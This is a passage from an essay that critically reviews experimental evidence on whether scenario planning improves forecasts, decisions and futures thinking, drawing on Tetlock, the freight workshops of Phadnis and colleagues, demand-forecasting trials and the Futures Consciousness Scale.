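Organisers of such exercises often finish by asking participants to adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100 percent, which can work well. In the port traffic example, dividing each probability by 1.28 gives 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, close to the 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 the official would have reached by listing every alternative.

It works there because the excess is spread fairly evenly over the outcomes. An exercise that describes twenty ways for Canada to break up, and hardly any ways for it to muddle through, adds most of the excess on one side. Imagine an expert who begins by giving a break-up 10 percent and survival 90 percent. After the exercise, her break-up scenarios add up to 68 percent while survival stays at 90, for a total of 158. Adjusting in proportion gives

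0.68 / 1.58 ≈ 0.43

for a break-up. The total is correct again, but her estimate is more than four times what it was, and she has learned nothing new about Canada. The new figure is an improvement only if the real chance of a break-up was above roughly 27 percent, halfway between her two estimates.

Tetlock's foxes did something similar. When he confronted the experts with their errors, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they had formed during the exercise. Collins reports that after this adjustment the foxes no longer forecast better than the hedgehogs. The exercise did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded. Tetlock later included a warning about probabilities that add up to more than 100% in his training for forecasters.

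### If scenarios are not meant as forecasts

Many scenario planners would say that Tetlock tested a use of scenarios they do not recommend. *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, describes its futures as plausible but not a forecast. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) summarises this view as holding that there are so many possible futures that people can imagine them only in terms of plausibility. Numerical probabilities can mislead too. *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Mechanical Dolphin's interview with Scoblic, raises the question of whether a 72 percent probability for a future event means anything or only appears to.

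Scenarios in an ordinary set may also overlap or leave gaps, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) presents four futures for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A triumphant China that dominated the world stage would presumably also be the leading power in Asia, as in the ascendant future, so the two overlap. This defence doesn't apply to the Canadian exercise, in which Tetlock divided one question into separate branches.

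Nor does a disclaimer settle how readers will respond. Carroll never told his students that Carter was going to win, and imagining the victory still affected their predictions. The official who reads about the port also has to decide what to do with her budget, and that decision depends on a probability even if nobody mentions one. Say that the rail link costs 10 million euros a year and would save 200 million in a year with a long closure. It pays for itself only if the chance of a closure is above

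10 / 200 = 5 percent.

At her old estimate of 3 percent she should leave the money where it is, and at 20 percent she should build the link. If a planner refuses to discuss probabilities, she has to rely on whatever estimate she formed from the story.

Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners can write stories about the distant future without giving them probabilities, then ask forecasters about nearer events that would show which way things are going. The Treasurers Roundtable slides pair four scenarios for China in 2050 with questions such as whether China would control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. Planners can check those forecasts within a reasonable time.

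### Unlikely events that people ignore

A story that raises someone's estimate may also correct one that was too low. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out that people simplify calculations by rounding small probabilities down to zero. Before the September 11 attacks, American aviation and law-enforcement authorities had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they found such a plot highly unlikely. An official who treats a 2 percent risk as no risk would be better off after a story that makes her take it seriously, even if she then slightly overestimates it.

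This can be true even though Tetlock found that experts tend to overestimate rare events. His questions named particular outcomes, so the experts had to consider the rare ones, whereas an agency can ignore a danger that nobody has raised. Stories are therefore probably most useful for dangers that an organisation is not discussing, and riskiest for those that already dominate its meetings.

People can learn useful lessons from a scenario even if it is unlikely. In 2001, an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that hospitals lacked the capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict. Both problems matter in other epidemics, so participants could learn from the exercise without believing that a smallpox attack was likely.

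Imagining can improve people's memory of their own forecasts too. Experts often remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and this hindsight bias makes it hard to learn from mistakes. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about past conditions brought both foxes' and hedgehogs' recollections closer to what they had actually predicted. However, when Tetlock had them imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 percent.

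### Fiction in security policy

Montgomery and Nelson write mainly about governments that commission fictional scenarios about artificial intelligence and other new technologies in war. They support the practice in principle but think it can lead to several errors. Officials may anchor on one scenario, using it as the starting point for every later estimate, even when they have received others too. Frightening stories lead people to treat a possible event as a probable one, and detailed stories encourage the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

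Dramatic scenarios can also take attention away from ordinary ones. The paper cites the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who observed that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Besides any effect on people's probability estimates, planning for this attack made an accidental war more likely, because it encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch.

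The paper's best-known examples involve presidents. Ronald Reagan became more sensitive to the danger of nuclear war after watching *The Day After*, a film about one. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. These cases are suggestive, but nobody measured either president's probabilities before and after. Reagan had also received a briefing on the Pentagon's nuclear war plan, and his reading of the Bible had already led him to expect a nuclear Armageddon. Clinton's spending may have been sensible despite the novel's implausible premise, since a country can need better defences against disease for other reasons.

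Vivid fiction does not always influence policy. In Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor*, published years before September 11, an aircraft crashes into the Capitol. Any official could have read it, and journalists interviewed Clancy as a terrorism expert on the day of the attacks.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, including commonplace ones, and changing as little about the present world as possible. They also advise against heroic assumptions about technology and how quickly governments adopt it. This should keep stories closer to what is likely, but in fields that change quickly it can also exclude developments that later happen. In 2020 they advised against assuming machine-learning methods that did not yet exist, and a writer who followed that advice strictly would have left out much of what AI systems later did.

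## Does scenario planning improve the decisions made straight after it?

Many scenario planners would rather be judged on decisions than on probabilities. They argue that contrasting futures help people choose well even when nobody can say which future is likely. Few researchers have tested this. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) searched for studies of how scenario work affects people's thinking. She found only 16 suitable publications among 748 documents, and Thomas Chermack and Philip Tetlock accounted for about half of the work.

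### Wider ranges or higher confidence

Two early tests seemed to contradict each other on whether working with several futures reduces overconfidence, as consultants have long promised. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found that students put wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which means they had become less sure of their figures. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked for forecasts over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none, and a second, conflicting scenario did not reduce their confidence.

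Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the findings may disagree because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a comparison group, or because the students differed in how well they knew the subject. Crawford notes that the studies also differed in the time allowed, the material and the time horizon.

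| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | MBA students | Psychology undergraduates |
| Forecasts | Issues they chose themselves, such as a profit margin or market share | Social questions, such as world population or Chicago's murder rate |
| Distance into the future | 1 to 5 years | 10 to 50 years |
| Scenarios | Students wrote or read them, often over a week or more | Students read a paragraph, in a session of 45 minutes or less |
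| Group without scenarios | No | Yes |

The two studies could also both be right because their headline results measure different things. One measures the range of values people think possible, and the other measures how much they trust their own forecasts. For example, the transport official might expect the port to handle 10 million tonnes next year and be 90 percent sure that the figure will be between 9 and 11 million. After reading about a boom and a strike, she might widen the range to 7 to 13 million and still feel that she understands the port better than before.

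Some of the conflict remains, because Kuhn and Sniezek also measured ranges. According to Crawford, their readers became less uncertain after one scenario and more uncertain after a high and a low one. Schoemaker's students instead widened their ranges after a single scenario and narrowed them after writing extreme high and low ones, perhaps because they found the extremes hard to believe.

Wider ranges were probably an improvement for many of the MBA students. Ranges that people are 90 percent sure of typically contain the true figure only 50 to 60 percent of the time, according to *Unpacking the Future*, an article from the business school INSEAD. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the scenarios widened the ranges or the students just had more time to think. Kuhn and Sniezek's comparison group makes it clearer that scenarios raised confidence. But nobody could check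 fifty-year forecasts at the time, so their experiment can't show whether the change was an improvement. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (2025), a conference paper, still cites Schoemaker for a "proven" reduction in overconfidence.

Schoemaker thought that scenarios help by countering overconfidence with another bias. Detailed stories seem more likely than they are, so people take seriously some futures they would otherwise have ruled out. In his other two experiments, students made errors of this kind, such as assuming stronger links between events than were mathematically possible. However, the two biases cancel out only if they are about the same size, so someone who was only slightly overconfident could end up with a worse forecast.

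### Framing, and decisions that students rated themselves

A person shows framing bias when the wording of the options changes her choice. The official might accept a plan described as keeping 80 percent of the port's cargo moving, but reject the same plan when it is described as leaving 20 percent stranded. Reducing this bias makes her choices more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Some went through a full scenario process, and others did part of one, used traditional strategic-planning tools or served as a comparison group. In the scenario sessions, which lasted up to a day, students built the scenarios themselves with a facilitator's help. The full process reduced framing bias. Crawford reads the results as suggesting that the partial process may have been no better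 than no planning. If so, organisers who shorten a workshop could lose the benefit.

Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just spent a day on an unfamiliar method may think well of whatever they decide. The experiment is therefore evidence that scenario planning improves framing, but on decision quality it shows only that the students thought more highly of their decisions.

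Crawford looked for framing effects within scenario planning. She gave volunteers a high-threat or low-threat version of a short account of an organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company, and then had them work through separate stages of scenario planning. Even small changes in the information biased how the volunteers thought about causes and evaluated possible developments. She lists the lack of control conditions as a limitation, so her experiments can't show whether scenario planning reduces or increases these biases. But they suggest that the briefing at the start of a workshop can influence the scenarios people build.

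### Three workshops on freight investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make long-range decisions for a living. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants included owners of haulage companies, transport executives from large firms and government planners. Each agency wanted advice on its investments for the next 30 years and told the participants that it would use their answers.

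Two to five days before a workshop, the experts completed an online questionnaire. In the first two studies, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of organisations similar across groups. The experts read a brochure about their scenario before they arrived.

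In the morning, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. Every expert divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three that they thought would be a waste of money. The group discussed the vote, and people could change their minds. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire again.

After lunch the groups came together, watched all the videos and explained their votes to one another. They discussed which investments were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and which made sense only in particular scenarios. Then they completed the questionnaire for the last time.

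At the state transport department, experts changed 189 of 343 judgements (55 percent) between the first questionnaire and the last, either in what they recommended or in how confident they were. At the port, experts changed 198 of 285 (70 percent), but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* tells managers that participants' confidence in their choices "never wavered". That overstates the result, because an expert who became surer about a railway and less sure about a road could leave the average unchanged.

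Answers to the questionnaire before lunch suggest that experts at the port changed their judgements partly because of how useful each investment had been in their group's scenario. When experts changed their judgement of an investment their group had found useful, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 percent of all changes. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall. Similarly, in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, scenarios about rising numbers led students to make higher forecasts.

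These judgements changed, but there is no reason to think they improved. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so chance influenced what experienced planners recommended for a real port that morning. An organisation that shows its executives only one future likewise risks letting the choice of scenario sway their decisions.

At the federal agency, 27 experts each chose a strategy for 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that kind of infrastructure.

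| Strategy | Choices before | Choices after all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (least flexible) | 229 | 176 |
| Option 2 | 53 | 54 |
| Option 3 | 43 | 81 |
| Option 4 (most flexible) | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 351 | 351 |

In the study by Phadnis and colleagues, experts came to prefer more flexible strategies, but it is unknown whether these were better, because nobody compared the choices with an independent standard. Flexibility is valuable when an agency may have to change course, but it can also delay work that is needed in every future. The researchers note that American engineers had given the country's roads a D grade, and that experts may have kept choosing specific projects because they thought the need was urgent.

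### How much the freight workshops prove

The researchers could not set up a comparison group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People who answer the same questions twice within a week often give slightly different answers. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, so small fluctuations were more likely to register as changes at the port, which may explain part of the gap between 70 and 55 percent. A day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues could also have changed opinions without any scenarios.

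Random assignment makes the morning results more convincing, because experts given different scenarios act as comparison groups for one another. But the same experts also cast the votes that labelled each investment useful or wasteful. An expert who came to favour a railway during the discussion would give it more chips and then recommend it in the questionnaire, so part of the match between votes and recommendations may reflect the same opinion measured twice. The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. The paper reports that chance alone would produce such differences less than once in a thousand, but a simple one-sided binomial test on the published counts gives a figure closer to once in a hundred.

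In both of the first two studies, experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed only about 36 percent of their judgements. This is partly because someone who already supports a project with complete certainty can only become less supportive or less certain. These experts may also have been resistant to new ideas.

The result on flexibility has a different weakness. The researchers' test treats the 351 choices as if 351 people had made one each, when 27 people made 13 each. An expert who comes to value flexibility will probably switch several answers together. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. If the correlation were 0.3, the 351 choices would be worth about as much as

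351 / (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 76

independent ones. The test also ignores the fact that the same people answered before and after, which usually makes a real change easier to detect. The two simplifications pull in opposite directions, and the published totals don't reveal which matters more.

Counting how many answers each expert switched would make the result clearer. On average, each expert chose the least flexible option for about 8.5 of the 13 kinds of infrastructure before the workshop and 6.5 after it. The finding is solid if most of the 27 experts switched about two answers, but it is weak evidence about experts in general if five switched ten or eleven each and the others switched none. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, and the afternoon discussion had just focused on investments that suit only some futures, so the experts could have guessed which answers the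 organisers hoped for. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to give those answers.

All of this took place within a week and involved a single exercise, whereas companies like Shell use scenarios continually. The experts were also not accountable for their recommendations. Even when people leave a workshop with better judgement, their employers may not benefit. Phadnis (2025) writes in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organisations fail to build the lessons into their decisions.

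### Engineers and students choosing a design

Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, included a comparison group. They asked 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students in Denmark to choose between two product concepts that differed in cost and environmental impact. All 47 then chose between two new concepts, and 28 of them also received a pair of scenarios for each concept. Participants had ten minutes for each choice. After both choices, they rated their own decision-making, and the researchers grouped the ratings into seven good practices, such as considering uncertainty.

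Compared with the others, participants who saw scenarios did better on six of the seven practices. The biggest difference was in considering uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating rose by 0.14, while that of the comparison group fell by 0.32, which gives an estimated effect of

0.14 − (−0.32) = 0.46.

So most of the apparent benefit came from a decline in the comparison group, which had no scenarios. For three other practices, the scenario group did not improve, and the comparison group declined more. None of the differences was statistically significant, although such a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

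The scenario group did worse on only one practice, considering alternatives, which scenario planning is supposed to encourage. That difference was also small. Parolin and colleagues suggest that the extra material took up time participants would otherwise have spent on other solutions. They conclude that scenarios tend to produce "higher quality decisions", but they never assessed whether anyone had chosen the better concept. At most, the scenarios slightly changed how participants rated their own decision-making.

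### Scenarios alongside demand forecasts

Researchers can more easily tell whether decisions improved if they know the right answer. For *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) therefore invented the data. They showed 68 business students the past 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets. Sales varied at random around 125 units a week, with no trend, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. One group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

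The students made their forecasts and then divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the six products. The researchers calculated each plan's expected sales and how well it would serve customers.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Average customer service level | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
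| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

In this study, both the judgements and the decisions got worse. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with those of a statistical program, the groups' production plans no longer differed significantly. This suggests the scenarios harmed the plans by harming the forecasts.

People who forecast from a chart tend to rely too much on the latest figure. Students who were also given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario seem to have believed the one that agreed with that figure and ignored the other, so the two didn't balance each other. Suppose a product has fairly steady sales and last week's figure was 20 units below average. If we leave out the smaller terms in the researchers' statistical model, a typical forecast is about 21 units too low without scenarios (1.06 × 20) and about 30 units too low with them (1.52 × 20).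 Students who saw only the charts more or less repeated last week's figure, while students with scenarios expected sales to fall further.

The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, students greatly underestimated how much sales varied. Yet those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. These ratings are a good reason to distrust participants' own reports of better decisions, including those of Meissner and Wulf's students.

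Other experiments on demand forecasting had similar results. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), by a team that included the same three researchers, reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), by Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, also reports that scenarios raised confidence. According to Goodwin and colleagues, a 1987 study found that scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate.

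These experiments are far from what scenario planners do. The students forecast a single week and read scenarios that somebody else had written. The 2019 sales figures also came from a formula, so the stories contained no information about them, whereas a real manager who hears about a dispute with a key supplier should take it into account. But the students used the stories selectively, to support what they already saw in the chart, rather than simply trusting them too much. Managers could also use scenarios selectively, even when the scenarios contain real information.

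### Two recent trials with opposite results

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied why managers stick with a strategy after it has stopped working. People played several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who used scenario analysis were more likely to make the change, because it helped them believe in a new strategy. The effect also depended on how well they had been doing before.

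The players' decisions improved by the rules of this game. But the game rewarded change, so the result doesn't show whether players judged the situation better or had become more willing to try something new. A company whose old strategy still works would want only the better judgment. Researchers could separate the two by adding a version of the game in which players do best by keeping their original strategy.

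A much larger trial found no benefit. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) surveyed 6,594 American firms over five years. They paid business owners for accurate forecasts of their next quarter's revenue and checked them against records from a payments company. Only 18 percent of the forecasts came within 10 percent of the actual figure, and on average they were 16 percent too optimistic.

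In two of the ten survey rounds, the researchers randomly assigned some firms to consider scenarios before making their forecasts. This had no measurable effect on accuracy, bias or the owners' overconfidence. But showing owners a dashboard of their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about two percentage points.

This is the strongest test of whether judgement improved, because it used real money, real outcomes and random assignment. It tests scenario planning less well, because the whole survey took 10 to 12 minutes and the forecasts were for only three months ahead. An organiser of two-day workshops could reasonably reply that the owners had barely started planning. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that spending a few minutes on a best case and a worst case makes forecasts more realistic.

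### From a same-day answer to an ability

The last questionnaire covered the same kinds of infrastructure as before, and the freight experts answered it just after watching the videos and listening to their colleagues. Their new preference for flexible strategies could reflect a general lesson about planning under uncertainty, or only a conclusion about American freight. To find out, researchers could ask the same 27 people several months later where a region should build hospitals, and compare their answers with those of similar experts who had not attended a workshop.

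Schmidt and Bjork's work on training suggests that an exercise with no immediate benefit might still develop an ability. A manager who leaves a workshop confused about her old assumptions might make a worse decision that afternoon and a better one the next year. Organisers who argue this need to test participants again later, even more than organisers whose participants improve on the day.

Bloom and colleagues came closest to testing for a lasting effect. They surveyed firms about every six months, so they could check whether owners who had considered scenarios forecast better in a later round. Those owners did no better, even though they had practised the same task.

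## Do participants think differently about the future afterwards?

A good decision may come from a single useful piece of information rather than a better ability to anticipate, so some researchers have tried to measure changes in the participants themselves. Most rely on self-reports, which can show whether people feel more hopeful or believe they learned something, but are a poor way to find out whether the transport official could now plan for the missing train drivers.

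### What the Futures Consciousness Scale measures

The most developed instrument is the Futures Consciousness Scale, which Ahvenharju created with a team of psychologists and futures researchers. They collected definitions of future-oriented thinking, mostly by futures researchers, and sorted the qualities mentioned in them into five dimensions. Then they tested 160 statements, many from existing psychological questionnaires, and kept 20. A revised version has four statements for each dimension.

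| Dimension | What it covers | One of the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Time perspective | Thinking long-term and seeing how events follow one another | "I think about how things might be in the future" |
| Agency beliefs | Believing that one can influence what happens | "I am always optimistic about my future" |
| Openness to alternatives | Questioning accepted truths and looking for other paths | "I am often on the lookout for new ideas" |
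| Systems perception | Seeing connections between human and natural systems | "I have had the experience of feeling 'at one' with nature" |
| Concern for others | Caring about the future of other people and later generations | "I show concern and care for peers" |

Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5, and their score is the average. A few statements count in reverse, such as one about finding philosophy boring.

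The scale did well in the usual psychological checks. People who score high on one of its five dimensions tend to score high on the others, which suggests that the dimensions belong together. High scorers also report more altruistic, civic and environmentally friendly behaviour, and they don't seem unusually keen on social approval. But none of these checks compared people's scores with how well they imagine or judge possible futures. Ahvenharju thinks that proving high scorers form better pictures of the future may be too daunting.

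The statements also reflect what futures researchers admire. A ruthless commodity trader might anticipate shortages well but score low on concern for others, while a kind, optimistic person who is always taken by surprise might score well overall. Ahvenharju accepts that the scale is partly normative. In her study of 18 members of the Finnish elite, the three who were most sceptical of radical policies to cut consumption had the lowest overall average (3.7, against 4.0 for everyone else) but the highest average for critical thinking. Three people are too few to generalise from, but their results show how an overall score can hide a quality that matters for judging futures.

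### A stable trait or something people can develop

Anyone who uses the scale before and after a workshop assumes that the workshop could raise the score. Ahvenharju sees futures consciousness as an inborn capacity that people can develop through experience and education, but not as a skill that someone can teach them. Some of its parts are probably easier to change than others. Openness to experience is a fairly stable personality trait, whereas some studies suggest that people can learn systems thinking.

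She recommends the scale for measuring the effect of foresight exercises, but wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet tested whether it could detect such effects. Ahvenharju's team had shown that people's scores are reasonably stable on retesting, but not that they rise when people get better at anticipating. Some of the scale's statements could hardly register an improvement. For example, someone who has once felt at one with nature will presumably still say so after a workshop, whatever they learned there.

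### Two workshops for Finnish farmers

*Futures participation as anticipatory practice* (Armanto, 2024) used an early version of the scale to test two one-day workshops on farming and climate change, held in southern Finland in November 2017. Of the 47 participants, 23 were farmers, and most of the others were farm advisers, project workers, researchers and students.

Participants first imagined their own lives 20 years ahead. After talks by a futures researcher and a farmer, they revisited these images to see whether anything had changed. Small groups then drew a futures wheel, a diagram of the consequences that might follow from one development. They finished by sketching futures they hoped for and listing actions that could lead to them. These exercises were much more active than reading a finished narrative.

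Armanto asked everyone to complete the scale two days before the workshop, or on arrival if they had forgotten, and again two weeks after it. Only 26 people (55 percent) completed it both times. Their answers on three of the five dimensions were not consistent enough to be reliable, so Armanto dropped four of the 20 statements, which left time perspective with only one statement.

Overall, the scores did not change. Armanto used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number and size of the rises with those of the falls, and got a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, which means that the rises and falls balanced almost exactly. The median score rose from 3.75 to 3.89 at the first workshop and fell from 4.25 to 3.94 at the second. Only seven people from the second workshop answered twice, and the fall in their scores could easily be regression to the mean.

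Armanto sees some potential in the answers to individual statements. Agreement with each of the five statements on agency beliefs rose after the workshop, but only by one to three people. The largest rise was in systems perception, where the number agreeing with one statement went from 14 to 20. Judging by the numbering of the original scale, that statement was about feeling at one with nature. A day of talking about soil and climate may have reminded people of such moments, but feeling at one with nature has little to do with anticipating.

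### What 26 pairs of answers can exclude

A study this small can easily miss a modest effect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using the ordinary 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With 26 pairs of answers, the average shift would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84) / √26 ≈ 0.55

standard deviations of the difference scores. A difference score is one person's second score minus her first, and the standard deviation describes how much these differences vary between people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The formula is an approximation, and the exact figure is slightly higher.

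If the standard deviation was 0.4 points, for example, the workshops would have had to raise the average score by 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 points. To have the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, Armanto would have needed

(2.80 / 0.2)² = 196

pairs, which is more than four times the number of people who attended.

This calculation describes what the study was likely to find, as judged before anyone answered a question. The answers narrow the plausible size of the average shift a little more. Because the rises and falls balanced, the best estimate of that shift is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. A large average rise among these 26 people is therefore unlikely, but a rise of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations is quite possible. Some individuals may also have changed a lot in opposite directions.

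Armanto gives other reasons why the scores may not have changed. Participants already rated themselves highly. Before the workshop, 25 of the 26 agreed with the single remaining statement on time perspective, which left little room for an increase. One day may also be too short to change qualities that depend partly on personality. Armanto contrasts this result with an earlier study in which a futures workshop did raise awareness of ways to limit climate change and adapt to it. That would fit the view that such workshops inform people more easily than they change them.

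Even a much larger study with the same result would not show that participants had failed to get better at anticipating. Suppose the transport official learns a sound procedure for thinking through possible futures at a workshop. She already thought about the future a good deal and still does, so she gives herself a 4 both times. Her score might even fall, because discovering how many possibilities she used to overlook may make her judge herself more harshly. Her score could also rise without any improvement in her ability to anticipate. She could leave the workshop inspired, give herself a 5, and recommend another rail link when the drivers fall ill.

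### What the farmers said months later

In February 2018, three months after the workshops, Armanto sent the 23 farmers a survey with open questions, and 13 replied. Armanto then interviewed six of them that spring, choosing people whose answers had raised further questions.

The replies were much more encouraging than the scores. One farmer said that learning to see things more broadly had made them less negative, and that thinking alone or with like-minded people turns gloomy. Another contrasted the company of the workshop with "100 ha of solitude". Armanto groups what the interviewees described into five activities: pondering alternatives, widening their perspectives, working out where they wanted to go, developing the farm and connecting with others.

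Some of this sounds like anticipation. One farmer considered scenarios about buying more fields or improving the soil. Another wanted to find a clear direction but feared taking out a million-euro loan that would tie the farm to one plan for 30 years. The second farmer was weighing the value of keeping options open, as the American freight experts did when they came to prefer flexible strategies.

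However, farmers have to think about next year's crops and the next decade's debts whether or not they attend workshops. Armanto did not interview them beforehand, so the farmer who tries out every scenario may always have done so. The ten farmers who never replied may also have got less out of the day than those who did. Armanto says the interviews describe possible uses of the experience and do not prove that the workshops had an effect. They are good evidence that some people still remembered and valued the workshop months later, but not that anyone had learned to think in a new way.

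### Students who read fiction about energy

The same scale gave a different result with readers of fiction. In *Futures Consciousness and Energy Literacy*, Cuevas tested American study-abroad students in Madrid in spring 2023. Their courses included fiction about energy and climate, such as Ursula Le Guin's *The New Atlantis* and parts of a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson. The 43 students with usable answers took the test in February and again in late March.

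| Dimension | Before | After | Students who rose | Students who fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time perspective | 3.90 | 4.17 | 26 | 5 |
| Agency beliefs | 3.35 | 3.53 | 19 | 13 |
| Openness to alternatives | 3.46 | 3.60 | 25 | 13 |
| Systems perception | 4.05 | 4.29 | 26 | 10 |
| Concern for others | 4.17 | 4.27 | 22 | 11 |

The average score across all five dimensions rose by about 0.19 points. On time perspective, 26 students' scores rose and five fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 5,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The split for agency beliefs could easily be due to chance.

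The two results may not conflict, although stories appeared to do more for these students than a full day of group work did for the farmers. Whether Armanto's study excludes a rise of 0.19 points depends on how much the individual changes varied. Such a rise would be just outside the margin of error if their standard deviation was 0.4 points, but well inside it if the standard deviation was 0.6.

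The students also read the stories as part of courses in environmental policy or in writing about climate justice, with weeks of teaching and discussion, and no comparison group took the same courses without the fiction. Students who dropped out or did not complete the second test may have been less interested in the subject. A month of lessons about long-term dangers would probably lead students to describe themselves as somewhat more concerned with the long term. Cuevas concludes that the readings influenced futures consciousness, but it is safer to conclude that students described themselves a little differently by the end of a course that included the readings.

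### A large shift towards intuition

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reported much larger changes. The study covers 170 people, from line workers to executives, in ten American organisations, although its subtitle mentions four companies. Participants joined scenario projects, usually with two or three workshops, in which they identified uncertainties, discussed scenarios written by the research team and compared the risks and returns of their decisions in each scenario.

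Participants completed the General Decision-Making Style Survey before the first session and again at the end of the scenario work. The survey asks people to rate 25 statements about five decision-making styles from 1 to 5. Rational deciders search for facts and compare options logically, while intuitive ones trust hunches and feelings. Dependent deciders look for advice, avoidant ones put decisions off, and spontaneous ones decide on impulse. Another 44 people completed the survey twice without doing scenario planning.

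| Style | Scenario group | Comparison group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 | −1.06 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 | +1.13 |
| Dependent | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 | +0.65 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 | −1.15 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 | −0.62 |

These shifts are enormous for a supposed habit, and they are hard to take at face value. The survey measures how people usually make important decisions, and most participants can't have made many between the first workshop and the last. They may have described how they had just worked in the scenario sessions, or how they now hoped to decide. Repeating the survey six months later would have shown whether their habits had changed.

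The comparison group does not settle the matter. Its members were volunteers who rated themselves much less rational at the start than the scenario participants did. Nearly half were line workers, compared with about one in six of the scenario participants whose jobs are known. The paper also lists the lack of a comparison group among its limitations, even though it describes one. The researchers ran the projects themselves using a method that Chermack had developed, so participants may have had some idea of what the researchers hoped to find.

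Even if the habits did change, it is unclear why this would be an improvement. Bodin and colleagues argue that imagining several futures is like creating memories of them, which gives people better intuitions. But participants agreed less afterwards with statements about checking facts and deciding systematically. A few workshops on the distant future don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. An official who leaves such a workshop more willing to follow her hunches about a port may make worse decisions.

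Asking more people for advice and postponing fewer decisions could help an official, since a colleague may know about a danger she has missed. But she could also ask people who share her assumptions and settle on the wrong plan sooner.

### What people learn from one another

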